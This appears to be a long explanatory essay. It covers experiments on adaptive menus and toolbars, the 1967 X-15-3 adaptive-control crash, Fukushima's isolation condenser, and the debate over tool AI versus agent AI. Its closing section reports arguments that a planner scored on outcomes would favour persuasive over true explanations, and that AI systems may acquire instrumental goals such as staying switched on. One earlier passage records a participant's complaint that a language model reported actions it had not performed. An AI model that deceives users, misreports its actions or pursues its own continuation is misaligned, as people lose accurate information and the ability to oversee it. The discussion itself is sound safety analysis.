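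Twenty-seven students each made 200 selections with every menu, took a short break, and then repeated the same 200. They could customise the adaptable menu only during the break. The sequences of selections came from 20 weeks of an office assistant's work in Microsoft Word, but the researchers disguised the commands ("File, New" became "Cities, Paris") so that knowing Word wouldn't help.

| Menu | First run (seconds) | Second run (seconds) | Second run, for the 22 who customised properly | People who liked it best |
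|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 327 | 307 | 302 | 4 |
| Adaptable | 411 | 319 | 301 | 15 |
| Adaptive | 354 | 332 | 327 | 8 |

In the second run, the adaptive menu was about 8 per cent slower than the static one, or an eighth of a second per selection. The difference was statistically significant whichever order people used the menus in. The adaptable menu was faster than the adaptive one only among people who had already tried another menu. Four of the five people who failed to customise properly had used the adaptable menu first, perhaps because they hadn't yet seen why customising would help. Findlater tested this explanation with 30 more people and found no significant effect, though the test had little statistical power.

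The static menu's advantage over the adaptive one is weaker evidence against adaptation than it seems. The static menu's designers knew exactly what the task would require, so its top section held the best possible four items. The adaptive menu started with the same four, so most of its changes were likely to make it worse. Findlater and McGrenere acknowledge that designers could rarely achieve such a good layout in practice. The adaptive menu did beat a fixed menu designed without knowledge of the task. During the first run, the adaptable menu was an ordinary menu with an empty top section, and it took 411 seconds, compared with 354 for the adaptive menu.

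The times also exclude customising, which took 142 seconds on average. Participants who customised properly then saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need nearly 1,100 selections to make up the time. That is roughly five months of the assistant's use of these menus.

Fifteen of the 27 participants preferred the adaptable menu, which they changed themselves. This was significantly more than the four who preferred the static menu, but not significantly more than the eight who preferred the adaptive one. Sixteen thought they were most efficient with the adaptable menu, although it was no faster than the static one. Fifteen found the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and six complained that it was inconsistent.

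### Separating accuracy from predictability

An adaptive menu can annoy people because it predicts wrongly or because they can't tell what it will predict. In 2006, Gajos and colleagues began to separate these causes by adding three kinds of adaptation to Word. The first copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals where they were. The second moved buttons from pop-up menus to the main toolbar, which pushed other buttons aside. The third highlighted useful buttons in magenta.

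Twenty-six people used these versions and an unchanging one to draw flowcharts, sort quotations and edit posters. Their times were too variable to show much, but they clearly preferred the version with the extra toolbar. The interface promoted the most recently used commands for half of the participants and the most frequently used commands over about 20 actions for the other half. The second method was slightly less predictable, but the choice of method made no detectable difference.

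Eight experienced users then did a simpler task, in which the computer showed them which button to press. They were significantly faster with the copying version than with the unchanging one. The moving version's advantage over the unchanging one fell just short of significance. Users were faster with both adaptive versions when the program promoted the right button 70 per cent of the time than when it did so 30 per cent of the time.

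In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces* (2008), Gajos, Everitt and colleagues varied the two properties independently. They called an algorithm predictable if users could easily model its strategy in their heads. They defined accuracy as the share of times the extra toolbar contained the button the user needed.

The predictable toolbar always showed the eight most recently used buttons, so someone who had just inserted a table could be sure that the table button would be there next time. The unpredictable toolbar changed its contents at random, to simulate the worst case of an algorithm too complicated to understand. The researchers fixed the sequence of buttons to be used and the contents of the random toolbar in advance, so that each toolbar contained the needed button either 50 or 70 per cent of the time. The two toolbars could therefore be equally accurate, but users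 could not predict when the random one would contain the button they needed.

Twenty-three people used all four combinations, pressing 60 buttons with each. They rated their experience on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Toolbar | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | "Predictable" | "In control" | "Frustrating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 196 | 2.41 | 3.19 | 4.23 |
| Random | 70% | 176 | 3.00 | 4.27 | 2.55 |
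| Most recent | 50% | 199 | 3.82 | 4.41 | 3.50 |
| Most recent | 70% | 177 | 4.43 | 5.05 | 2.73 |

Greater accuracy saved about 20 seconds, while predictability made no significant difference to speed. People also used the toolbar more when it was more accurate. When it showed the button they needed, they clicked it there 86 per cent of the time at the higher accuracy and 71 per cent at the lower. Predictability and accuracy both made people feel more in control. That feeling is weak evidence that a person actually controls a machine, because it grew with accuracy even when the toolbar was random and nobody could influence what it showed. The average rating for control in that case rose from 3.19 to 4.27.

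Gajos and colleagues conclude that accuracy had a stronger effect than predictability on performance and on some of the ratings. This is true of the changes they made, but there is no common scale for comparing 20 percentage points of accuracy with a switch from random to most recent. Even the "predictable" toolbar scored only 4.12 on average for predictability. Using it well meant remembering the last eight buttons, and many people probably didn't bother.

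Eye-tracking data gave some evidence that predictability helped a little. People looked first at the random toolbar and failed to find the button 41 per cent of the time, close to the 40 per cent expected by chance. With the predictable toolbar, this fell to 34 per cent. But these figures come from only 16 people doing 22 sets of tasks between them.

In interviews, people often said the random toolbar seemed random but still assumed it was trying to "guess" or "help". Dennett's intentional stance couldn't have helped them predict it, because the toolbar's contents didn't depend on what the person was doing.

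### Menus that fade in

*Ephemeral Adaptation* (Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues, 2009) tested an adaptive menu that kept every item in its usual place. When someone opened a menu of 16 items, the three that the program predicted they would want appeared immediately, and the others faded in over a quarter or half a second.

The program guessed from recent and frequent choices and was right 64.5 per cent of the time. The researchers then altered 18 of the 126 guesses in each run. For half of the 24 participants, they turned right guesses into wrong ones, which lowered accuracy to 50 per cent. For the other half, they turned wrong guesses into right ones, which raised it to 79 per cent.

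When guesses were 79 per cent accurate, the menu with the half-second fade was significantly faster than an ordinary fixed menu, but the one with the quarter-second fade wasn't. At 50 per cent accuracy, the menus didn't differ significantly. Only 12 people used the less accurate version, so the experiment could easily have missed a small slowdown. When a guess was wrong, people found the item faster in the fixed menu.

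The team repeated the comparison at 79 per cent prediction accuracy with 24 new people, and the half-second fade again beat the fixed menu. They also tested a menu that highlighted the predicted items in light purple, which was no faster than the fixed menu. As in 2004, the most popular menu was not the fastest, with 12 people preferring the highlighting, 8 the fading and 4 the fixed menu.

### Why the results differ

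A simple calculation accounts for much of the disagreement. Suppose that a program guesses right in a share *a* of cases, that a right guess saves *s* seconds compared with a fixed menu, and that a wrong one costs *c* seconds. Adaptation then saves time on average if

a × s > (1 − a) × c

which means that *a* must be greater than c/(s + c). If a right guess saves as much as a wrong one costs, the program has to be right more than half the time. If a wrong guess costs twice as much as a right one saves, it has to be right more than two thirds of the time.

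Moving the layout raises *c*, because people then look for things in the wrong place. When the guess is wrong, copying a button to an extra toolbar wastes little more than a glance, and fading wastes a fraction of a second. Even if users can't predict what the program will suggest, in both designs they can rely on ordinary buttons staying in place.

The possible saving *s* also varies. In the Word toolbars, a good guess saved people from opening a pop-up menu, but in the split menus of 2004 it saved only a short mouse movement.

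Accuracy matters more than the formula suggests, because people stop trusting a program that is often wrong. Tsandilas and schraefel, in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques* (2005), asked 12 people to find countries in lists of 50 names, with a few names highlighted as suggestions. Five searches took 11.7 seconds when the suggestions were always right, 21.3 seconds when they were right 80 per cent of the time, and 29.1 seconds at 60 per cent. Part of the slowdown came from having fewer right suggestions. But people also took longer to find highlighted countries, averaging 2.31 seconds at perfect accuracy and 2.70 at 60 per cent. Nine of the 12 thought the less accurate version was wrong more than half the time. There was no version without suggestions, so the experiment can't show directly whether the suggestions were better than a plain list.

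Gajos and colleagues suspect that rapid change makes a menu less predictable, though they didn't test this. They point out that Sears and Shneiderman's split menus changed at most once per session, whereas Findlater and McGrenere's could change after every selection.

Practice probably makes changes to a layout more disruptive in one way and less disruptive in another. The more often someone has used a layout, the more a change disrupts her. *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption* proposes estimating this disruption from how strongly the user remembers where each function is, with memories that strengthen through learning and weaken through forgetting. This is more realistic than treating every change as equally disruptive. One student in the 2004 experiment made a similar point, saying that adaptive menus were fast "before you know where things are really". But practice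 also gives people time to learn how the program adapts, which would make its changes less disruptive.

It is harder to explain why people disliked the magenta highlighting in 2006 but liked the light purple highlighting in 2009. Findlater and colleagues suggest that their colour was subtler and their test screen less cluttered, but no experiment has tested those explanations separately.

### Five minutes in place of a month

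These experiments are good at establishing cause and effect because each participant does equivalent tasks with every version of the interface, in an order that varies between participants. If participants are consistently slower with the adaptive menu, the menu is very probably the reason.

The drawback of this control is that the experiments are short. The students made two hundred selections, about four weeks of the assistant's menu use, in five or six minutes. The experiment therefore could not show how people respond when a menu has changed during their holiday, or after they have used one layout for ten years. Field studies can cover longer periods but are harder to interpret. In 2002, McGrenere and colleagues found that 65 per cent of people preferred a version of Word they had customised, while 15 per cent preferred Microsoft's adaptive menus. But the customised version was also much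 simpler, so Gajos and colleagues doubt that adaptation explains the difference.

Rare failures are even harder to detect. The 27 students made 5,400 selections with the adaptive menu in the second run. A serious fault in the program that occurred once in 100,000 selections would have had about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in that run.

A wrong suggestion from the menu also does very little harm. The person ignores it and loses a second or so, and the program never presses a button itself. We can't infer from these experiments how well people would cope with a machine that acts on its predictions, such as an autopilot that adjusts its own settings.

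The experiments also provide little evidence about how well people can forecast what software will do. Gajos and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the toolbar during the task, because asking might have changed how they used it. Ratings collected afterwards show only how predictable a program felt. To measure how accurately people could predict it, researchers would have to stop the program, ask people what it would do next and count the correct answers.

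### Telling an interface how to behave

Newer adaptive software can create controls as well as rearrange them. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) describes programs based on language models that generate temporary controls when a user asks for them, so users can't have learned their positions beforehand. Even so, *Robust and continuous machine learning of usage habits to adapt digital interfaces* (2025) lists stability, accuracy and predictability among the criteria for whether people accept adaptation, and cites the 2008 experiment.

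In *Say It or Grab It?* (Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore headsets that displayed virtual panels in a real room. They searched boxes for virtual keys while handling interruptions such as simulated phone calls. In one condition, they placed the panels by hand or set their behaviour from a menu. In another, they told the system what they wanted, for example that a panel should follow them. A language model turned the request into objectives, and the system kept moving the panels to meet them. In a third condition, people could use both methods.

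The user therefore chose the goal, and the software worked out the steps. When asked whether the interface had behaved as expected, people gave manual control a median of 5.5 out of 7, speech 5.0 and the combination 6.0. The difference between manual control and speech wasn't statistically significant, but people reported spending more time correcting mistakes with speech. One participant said of manual control, "It is deterministic; I know what to expect". Another complained that the language model reported actions it hadn't performed.

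Nearly all of the 24 participants thought manual control was better for small changes, and 21 thought speech was better for complicated ones. The combination got the best ratings overall, but participants always tried it last, after practising both methods, so practice may explain some of its lead. More than half never opened the menu when they had both methods, though they could still drag panels by hand. One participant reported feeling more confident with a backup for when the system didn't understand.

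## Two accidents, one with an adaptive system and one with a passive one

Accident investigators study failures far more serious than a menu's wrong guess, and they can trace a single failure in detail. In 1967 a rocket plane with an adaptive control system broke up in flight, and in 2011 a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi overheated although it had a passive cooling system. "Passive" here means that heat and gravity drove the cooling water without pumps, though the system still had powered valves.

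### A gain that climbs until the controls tremble

The X-15 was a research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet before gliding home. Its tail surfaces steered it well near the ground, but at the top of the climb there was almost no air for them to push against, so small rockets had to turn the plane.

NASA and the US Air Force flew three of these planes. In two of them, the pilot selected the control system's gains. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96, which set its own gains. The gain in pitch, for example, is the number of degrees the tail moves for each degree per second of unwanted pitching. If denser air makes the tail ten times as effective, the gain has to fall to a tenth to keep the plane's response the same.

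An engineer could have made the gain depend on measurements of the air. The MH-96 took no such measurements, and found the right gain from the behaviour of its own controls. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe the method, which worked roughly like this:

1. The system raises the gain until the loop that drives the tail is on the verge of instability and begins a small, rapid oscillation.
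2. A filter picks out signals near the frequency of that oscillation, and a circuit measures their size.
3. If the oscillation is smaller than a preset level, motors turn the gain up. If it is larger, they turn the gain down.

The gain therefore stayed near the critical gain, the highest value at which the loop was stable. The MH-96 adjusted its pitch, roll and yaw gains separately in this way, so it was adaptive in the full sense, though it changed only those three numbers.

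The method could set the gain too low or too high. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain some signal near the chosen frequency. The circuit couldn't distinguish this signal from a real oscillation, so it lowered the gain too far. This usually did little harm, because the plane handled acceptably even at the minimum gain. Very large, slow signals drove the electronics to their limits and hid the small oscillation, so the gain kept rising past the critical value.

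The MH-96 nevertheless had a good record. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it flew 65 times from December 1961 and had only two lasting failures that affected its performance, one of which pilots noticed. Technicians found eight other failed components, none of which had affected a flight. Pilots rated the MH-96 about the same as the fixed-gain system for most phases of flight, and better in thin air. During re-entry, it damped out most of the plane's swings before the air grew dense, which the fixed-gain system usually did not.

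Some pilots distrusted the adaptive system at first, and occasionally felt that it was flying the plane instead of them. For example, the X-15-3 held its attitude as it slowed down, which gave pilots the impression that it didn't want to land. Thompson and Welsh trace most of these oddities to rate command, a feature in which the stick sets how fast the plane turns, rather than to the adaptation that people blamed. A fixed-gain system can have rate command too.

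There were also warnings on two flights, when the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll after the pitch gain had risen far above its critical value. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so when pitch control used all their available movement, none was left for roll.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 up for a full schedule of experiments. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the times of the main events:

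| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The B-52 releases the plane |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment on the right wingtip starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments |
| 10:31:40 | He starts rocking the wings for an experiment, banks too far, and the nose begins to drift to the right |
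| 10:33:05 | He takes direct control of the rockets with the left-hand stick |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns, the plane comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The tail surfaces begin to swing back and forth at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The plane begins to break up |

The electrical noise did much of its damage by causing the MH-96 to lower the gain, as it would have done for an oscillation. The lower gain mattered little by itself, but the designers also used the gain to switch the steering rockets on and off automatically, because a high gain normally meant thin air. The rockets came on when the average gain reached the 90 per cent level and went off when it fell to 60 per cent. The noise held the gain down, so the rockets were off for nearly all of the unpowered arc above the atmosphere.

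No light showed Adams that the rockets were off. Thompson and Welsh add that whenever he was due to perform a manoeuvre, the rockets had just come back on, so the plane responded normally. When he finally took manual control, he seems to have misread the main attitude display. He had switched it to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, but responded as if it were in its usual one. He turned the nose further off course until, at about 240,000 feet, the plane was flying sideways and went into a spin.

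During the spin, Adams's large control movements and the fast rotation hid the small oscillation that the gain circuit was meant to detect, and all three gains rose to their maximum. The pitch gain should have come down as the plane came out of the spin and fell into thicker air, but it didn't, and the tail began to oscillate.

The tail surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees per second. They were swinging through 20 degrees, so each sweep took about 0.77 seconds and a full cycle about 1.5 seconds. The plane went through roughly eleven cycles before it started to break up.

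That speed limit explains how a control loop can be steady for small movements and unstable for large ones. To follow a smooth wave of amplitude A degrees at f cycles per second, a surface needs a top speed of

2π × f × A

At 0.65 cycles per second, a surface limited to 26 degrees per second can swing about 6.4 degrees each way. If the controller commands a larger swing, the surface lags behind, and the delay grows with the size of the command. So even if the gain never changes, a test at one size doesn't predict the behaviour at every size, the way it would in a linear loop.

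### Whether the adaptation was to blame

Within about two years of the crash, Thompson and Welsh pointed out that a faster tail, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final oscillation. The MH-96 had functioned as its designers intended. But the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", they wrote, because in theory it should have coped with such practical compromises in the plane's design. They advised designers to choose an adaptive system only if it had distinct advantages over a good simple one.

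Later accounts often dropped the qualifications. Control theorists came to cite the crash as the standard example of the danger of adaptation without a proof of stability, and Nguyen still listed unstable adaptive control among its causes. The Aviationist's popular retelling, *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), attributes the oscillation to the adaptive system without qualification.

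Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, tested the theorists' view with a computer model of the plane and a reconstruction of the MH-96 based on published descriptions. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one of the two tail surfaces, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated plane drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, paused there, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin. The gain also began to oscillate. When they replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, the plane completed its flight despite the same fault. They conclude that with such a controller, all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have been safe.

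The resemblance is striking, but it is weak evidence about what happened in 1967. Dydek and colleagues chose the 80 per cent loss as an assumption, and nothing in the other investigations suggests that a tail surface lost its effectiveness in that way. They list the engine, the tail surfaces and the rudder as the plane's controls, but not the steering rockets, which Adams had to manage without. They describe a limit on how far the surfaces could move, but none on how fast. The simulation also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking and the recovery from the spin. The new controller's designers had built it to handle a loss of effectiveness, so this fault was a favourable test. In a journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) are more cautious and ask how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

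NASA reopened the case with *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014), which set out to resolve open questions about the failures of the aircraft's systems, including the adaptive one. Barshi and colleagues, three of the four people behind that review, put most of the blame elsewhere. Management hadn't required anyone to test the wingtip experiment in flight-like conditions, because it didn't count as critical to the flight. Adams got no warning from the aircraft or the ground controllers that his controls and instruments might be unreliable. The ground had seen erratic data from the first minute, yet the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported the spin. Barshi and colleagues think he would very probably have survived if the ground had called off the mission.

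They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, and they say the oscillations the system induced destroyed the plane. They also think Adams would probably have prevented the oscillations if he had switched the system off when he took manual control, as he was supposed to.

In *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014), Orr, Statler and Barshi used reconstructed flight data to examine the electrical, control and instrument failures together. In 2017 Orr concluded that the cause was a design error in the system's fixed filters, combined with the speed limits of the tail actuators, and not the adaptation.

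There is good evidence that such parts could cause trouble. Before the MH-96 first flew, engineers gave it a deep filter to stop it shaking the tail at the structure's natural frequencies. NASA's 1971 report says that the filter delayed the signals enough to cause new oscillations, and that the engineers reached an acceptable compromise only by lowering the whole range of gains. Speed-limited controls also contributed to the pilot's struggle with an oscillation on the first X-15 flight in 1959, two years before any X-15 had an adaptive system.

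The 2014 and 2017 findings don't corroborate each other as independent studies would, because Orr was the technical lead for the 2014 assessment, as he notes in *NASA's First Hypersonic Research Aircraft*. He also designs adaptive controllers, such as the one for rockets that he and VanZwieten present in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*. But Dydek and colleagues work on adaptive control too, so a professional interest in its reputation isn't a reason to trust one side over the other.

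Part of the disagreement is about what "the adaptive system" includes. Most of the electronics in the MH-96 never changed their behaviour. Barshi and colleagues can therefore be right that the MH-96 induced the oscillation even if Orr is right that the fault lay in its fixed parts.

The rest of the disagreement depends on what we compare the MH-96 with. If someone had frozen the pitch gain at its maximum as the plane left the spin, the oscillation would probably have started anyway, so in that comparison the changes in gain didn't cause it. But a fixed-gain system set for ordinary flight would never have had such a high gain, so compared with that system, the adaptation was necessary for the break-up.

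Orr's conclusion also fits the last 20 seconds better than the three minutes before them. The noise could switch off the rockets only because it could lower an adaptive gain, although the rule that switched them off at low gain was fixed. Engineers had seen a version of this problem during development, when a sharp stick movement could lower the gain enough to disengage the rockets briefly, and they had adjusted the circuit to prevent it.

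According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the original accident board recommended a heading indicator in the control room and medical tests for pilots' susceptibility to vertigo. The indicator would have shown the controllers that the plane was turning sideways, regardless of what was wrong with the gain.

### Fukushima's isolation condenser

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had two isolation condensers, each in its own raised tank of water. They worked like those in the BWRX-300, with steam condensing and running back down to the reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society, the steam line normally stayed open and the return line stayed closed. When reactor pressure got too high, valves in the return line opened and circulation started by itself. The tanks held enough water for about eight hours before someone had to refill them.

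The condensers started after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, and the operators then turned them on and off to stop the reactor from cooling too fast. They shut down condenser B at 15:03 and used only A after that. A little over half an hour later, the tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out both the AC power and the DC power from the batteries.

The physical conditions for cooling were still there, with steam below and cold water above, but the valves between them had closed. Each condenser had four main valves, two inside the steel containment around the reactor and two outside. If a condenser pipe broke, radioactive steam could escape from the building, so the designers had fitted an interlock that shut the valves when it detected a break. The interlock also shut them if its own DC supply failed, because it couldn't detect a break without power. This was a sensible precaution against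 leaks, but after the tsunami it shut off the one cooling system that needed no pumps.

TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, found that the two inner valves of condenser A had not closed completely, though it couldn't say how far open they were. They probably stopped partway because their motors ran on AC power, which failed while the valves were still moving. The main evidence, reported in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, is that the tank of condenser A was 65 per cent full that October, down from its usual 80 per cent. There was no sign of a leak, so some water must have boiled away. The tank of condenser B was still about 80 per cent full.

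This isn't much cooling. If 80 points on the gauge last eight hours, then 15 points last about an hour and a half. This estimate is crude because the water has to heat up before it boils and some of the loss may date from before the tsunami. The Science Council of Japan (2017) judged that the valves were almost completely closed and that the condenser didn't work after the power failed.

For more than two and a half hours, the control room had no indication of whether the valves were open or closed. Then some DC power returned temporarily, and lamps showed that the two outer valves of condenser A were closed. At 18:18 the operators opened them and saw steam, which meant that water was boiling in the tank. The steam soon stopped. They suspected that the inner valves had closed, and at 18:25 they shut one of the outer valves again.

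This news doesn't seem to have reached the managers at the site's emergency centre. By most accounts, they went on assuming that the condenser was running until shortly before midnight, about eight hours after the tsunami, when a reading showed very high pressure in the containment. The fuel had begun to fail long before then.

The official investigators didn't agree about everything. NAIIC (2012), the first independent commission chartered by Japan's parliament, wouldn't rule out that the earthquake itself had damaged the reactor. One of its members, writing for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, says the commission found it difficult to deny that Unit 1 had a small coolant leak. If it did, the loss of the condenser would be only part of the explanation. The possible leak and the condenser's status were still among the disputed points that Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority examined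 in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014).

The condensers in Unit 1, like those in the BWRX-300, would fall in the IAEA's category D. But the categories describe what a system needs to start and run, and Unit 1 lost its cooling because of a signal to stop. False signals of the same kind dominated the risk that Galushin and colleagues calculated for the BWRX-300.

### Fixed rules and misleading signals

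In both accidents, a simple fixed rule did harm because a signal no longer had its usual meaning. On the X-15-3, the rule switched the rockets off when the gain was low, because low gain normally meant dense air. After the arcing began, it meant only that there was noise on the line. At Fukushima, the interlock was designed to respond to a loss of power as a possible broken pipe, but the power had failed because of seawater in the basement. A "rockets off" light on the X-15-3 or a working valve lamp at Fukushima might have made a large difference.

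The labels "adaptive" and "passive" distract people from these rules. Theorists who knew that the X-15-3 had an adaptive controller looked for the fault in the adaptation, and some designed better adaptive laws that would have done nothing about the rocket switch. Someone told that a condenser is passive may likewise think about natural circulation and forget the valves. It's less clear that the word misled anyone at Fukushima, because failed instruments and poor communication are enough to explain the managers' mistake.

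One accident is enough to refute a universal claim. Fukushima shows that a power cut can cause a cooling system without pumps to fail, and the X-15 shows that an adaptive controller can contribute to a disaster after dozens of flights without one. Investigators can also learn much about how an accident happened, especially when they have recorded data and can rerun the event with one thing changed.

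A single accident is poor evidence about which kind of machine is safer. The three X-15s made 199 flights, 65 of them by the adaptive plane, and there was one fatal crash. If every flight had been equally dangerous, there would have been about a one in three chance that the plane that crashed was the adaptive one. But the flights weren't equally dangerous, and the adaptive plane, the X-15-3, probably flew more than its share of the riskiest missions because NASA considered it the best of the three for leaving the atmosphere. Dennehy and colleagues describe the crash as the only fatal accident to the crew of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, so there are no others to compare it with.

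Fukushima allows a comparison within the same accident. In Unit 2, next to Unit 1, the emergency cooling relied on a pump driven by a steam turbine. The operators had started it just before the power failed, and it kept running for almost three days though nobody could control it. It far outlasted the passive system in Unit 1. But this had much to do with which valves happened to be open when the tsunami arrived, and a few minutes' difference could have reversed the result.

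## AI systems designed as tools, and how predictable AI has proved

The adaptive controller on the X-15-3 changed three numbers in flight. A large AI model contains billions of numbers, but its developers usually stop changing them before anyone uses it, so in that sense the model is the more passive machine. But in debates about AI, "passive" usually means that a system answers questions or makes calculations without pursuing goals in the world. People call such a system tool AI, and have argued since at least 2012 about whether it would be safe and whether anyone would be content with it.

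### A route planner and its critics

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) is the best-known defence of tool AI. Karnofsky helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that studied the dangers of advanced AI. He thought the Institute had simply assumed that a very capable AI would act to maximise some quantity.

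Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. He reduced the difference between a tool and an agent to two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, whereas the agent carries out the action. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so he argued that they can usually choose to build the tool. He called it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive anyone.

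Some people objected that a program may need more data, and that collecting data is itself an action. Karnofsky answered that the program could recommend collecting the data and leave the decision to people. Others argued that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He replied that this was a reason for security measures against such people, since they were unlikely to slow down to apply a theory of safe goals.

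Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied the same year. He pointed out that most software doesn't make suggestions. A car adjusts its fuel mixture without asking the driver, and a trading program buys and sells within a fraction of a second. We notice the programs that give advice because they are the ones we deal with directly.

His more important objection was that "summarise the calculation" is harder than it sounds. A search through billions of possibilities has no short, complete summary, so the program needs some criterion for selecting what to tell the user. If programmers score explanations by how well things turn out afterwards, the program will favour explanations that get the user to act, whether or not they are true.

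Suppose a planner can recommend either of two routes to delivery drivers. The first would save 10 minutes, but it looks odd on the map, and only 40 per cent of drivers would accept it. The second would save 6 minutes, and 90 per cent would accept it.

average saving = chance of acceptance × saving if followed

The first route saves 4 minutes on average and the second saves 5.4. If programmers score a planner on minutes actually saved, it will recommend the second, and it would score higher still if it found wording that made drivers accept any route. If they instead score it on the minutes saved *supposing that the driver follows the route*, it will recommend the first and gain nothing from persuasion.

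*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes this distinction, which answers much of Yudkowsky's objection. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. The distinction also doesn't help users who can't check the advice. For example, a chemist who is told that a protein will cure a disease may have to trust that it will even fold into the right shape.

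### Why tools lose ground to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in a 2016 essay that agents would beat tools by acting faster and learning more. A person who needs a minute to check each of a tool's suggestions can check 480 in an eight-hour day, while an agent that takes a second over each decision can make 28,800, so companies that need speed will remove the person. In training, a system that can choose its own experiments, and how long to think about each problem, should learn more than one that passively receives whatever data people give it.

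The argument about use has held up well. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, saw strong economic and military incentives to build agents, and Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, reported that the major laboratories were developing increasingly autonomous ones. This is evidence about what people will buy, but tools are still just as useful where a mistake does more harm than a delay. A drug company that will spend years testing a molecule can take a week to review the program's reasons for suggesting it.

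The argument about training would matter more if it were right, because the best advisers would then have to be agents while they learned, even if they only gave advice afterwards. But it seems to conflate choosing which stored traffic records to study next, which requires no action outside the computer, with sending a car over a bridge at three in the morning to time the crossing, which does. Karnofsky's tool could choose the records itself and recommend the drive, though this would be somewhat slower.

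Drexler doubts that general ability has to come in the form of an agent. In his picture, it belongs to a large collection of services, each with a limited task, and one of those tasks is developing new services. Agents are just one kind of product the collection could supply. His favourite example is a translation system, which may draw on enormous knowledge about the world but only has to translate text. Drexler also separates learning from competence, since a system can learn during development and later use its skill without learning further.

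Limited tasks matter because of instrumental goals, which help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources or staying switched on. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains them through Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, by which a saw has to be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. Fourie regards an AI system as an artifact whose ends people impose on it, like Aristotle's bed, but argues that an imposed end can make other things necessary when the system pursues it for long enough. A translation program doesn't need to exist tomorrow to finish today's page, but a program told to keep a warehouse stocked for a year has to keep running and keep its budget.

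On this account, a machine's goal can come entirely from a person even when some of the steps towards it do not, which makes it hard to trace everything the machine does back to its makers and users. However, hypothetical necessity concerns only what an end requires, not what a system will try to get. A clock must be wound to keep time, but it does not try to get itself wound. An AI system will protect its budget only if it can work out that it needs one and has some means of protecting it.

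Fourie adds that training, users and infrastructure can combine by chance to produce such behaviour even when the imposed end doesn't require it. Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals as normal features of advanced AI and not expect to eliminate them. This seems right for the warehouse but too pessimistic for the translation, where Drexler's limits remove most of the need for such goals.

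Drexler warned that the AI services he proposed could help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build, and he left open how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent. Language models have since made it harder to keep each service to a limited task. One model can translate a letter or plan a year's work, depending on what someone types, so the task's limits are often no longer built into the system.

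### An AI that would only explain and predict

The most detailed recent design for an AI tool is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They wanted a system whose training objective would not depend on its interactions with the world. One of the uses they foresaw was helping researchers build more powerful AI safely.

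Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a fuller version in July 2026. They believe that language models acquire unintended goals from two sources. A model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to imitate human drives, and later training on people's ratings rewards answers for their effect on the raters. The new design tries to avoid both in three stages:

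1. Sort the training text into facts and claims. "The bridge is closed" becomes "a driver wrote at 8.10 that the bridge was closed". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements count as known facts.
2. Train a predictor to estimate how probable one statement is, given others. Never reward it for anything that happens as a result of its answers.
3. Surround the predictor with ordinary program code that people can inspect. Before releasing an answer, this code asks the predictor how likely harm would be with the answer and without it.

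The code withholds the answer if

log-odds of harm with the answer − log-odds of harm without it > α

where α is a limit that people set. Suppose that the chance of some harm is 1 in 1,000 if the system stays silent and 1 in 100 if it answers. The answer multiplies the odds by about ten, which makes the difference about 2.3. With α set at 1, the code would withhold it.

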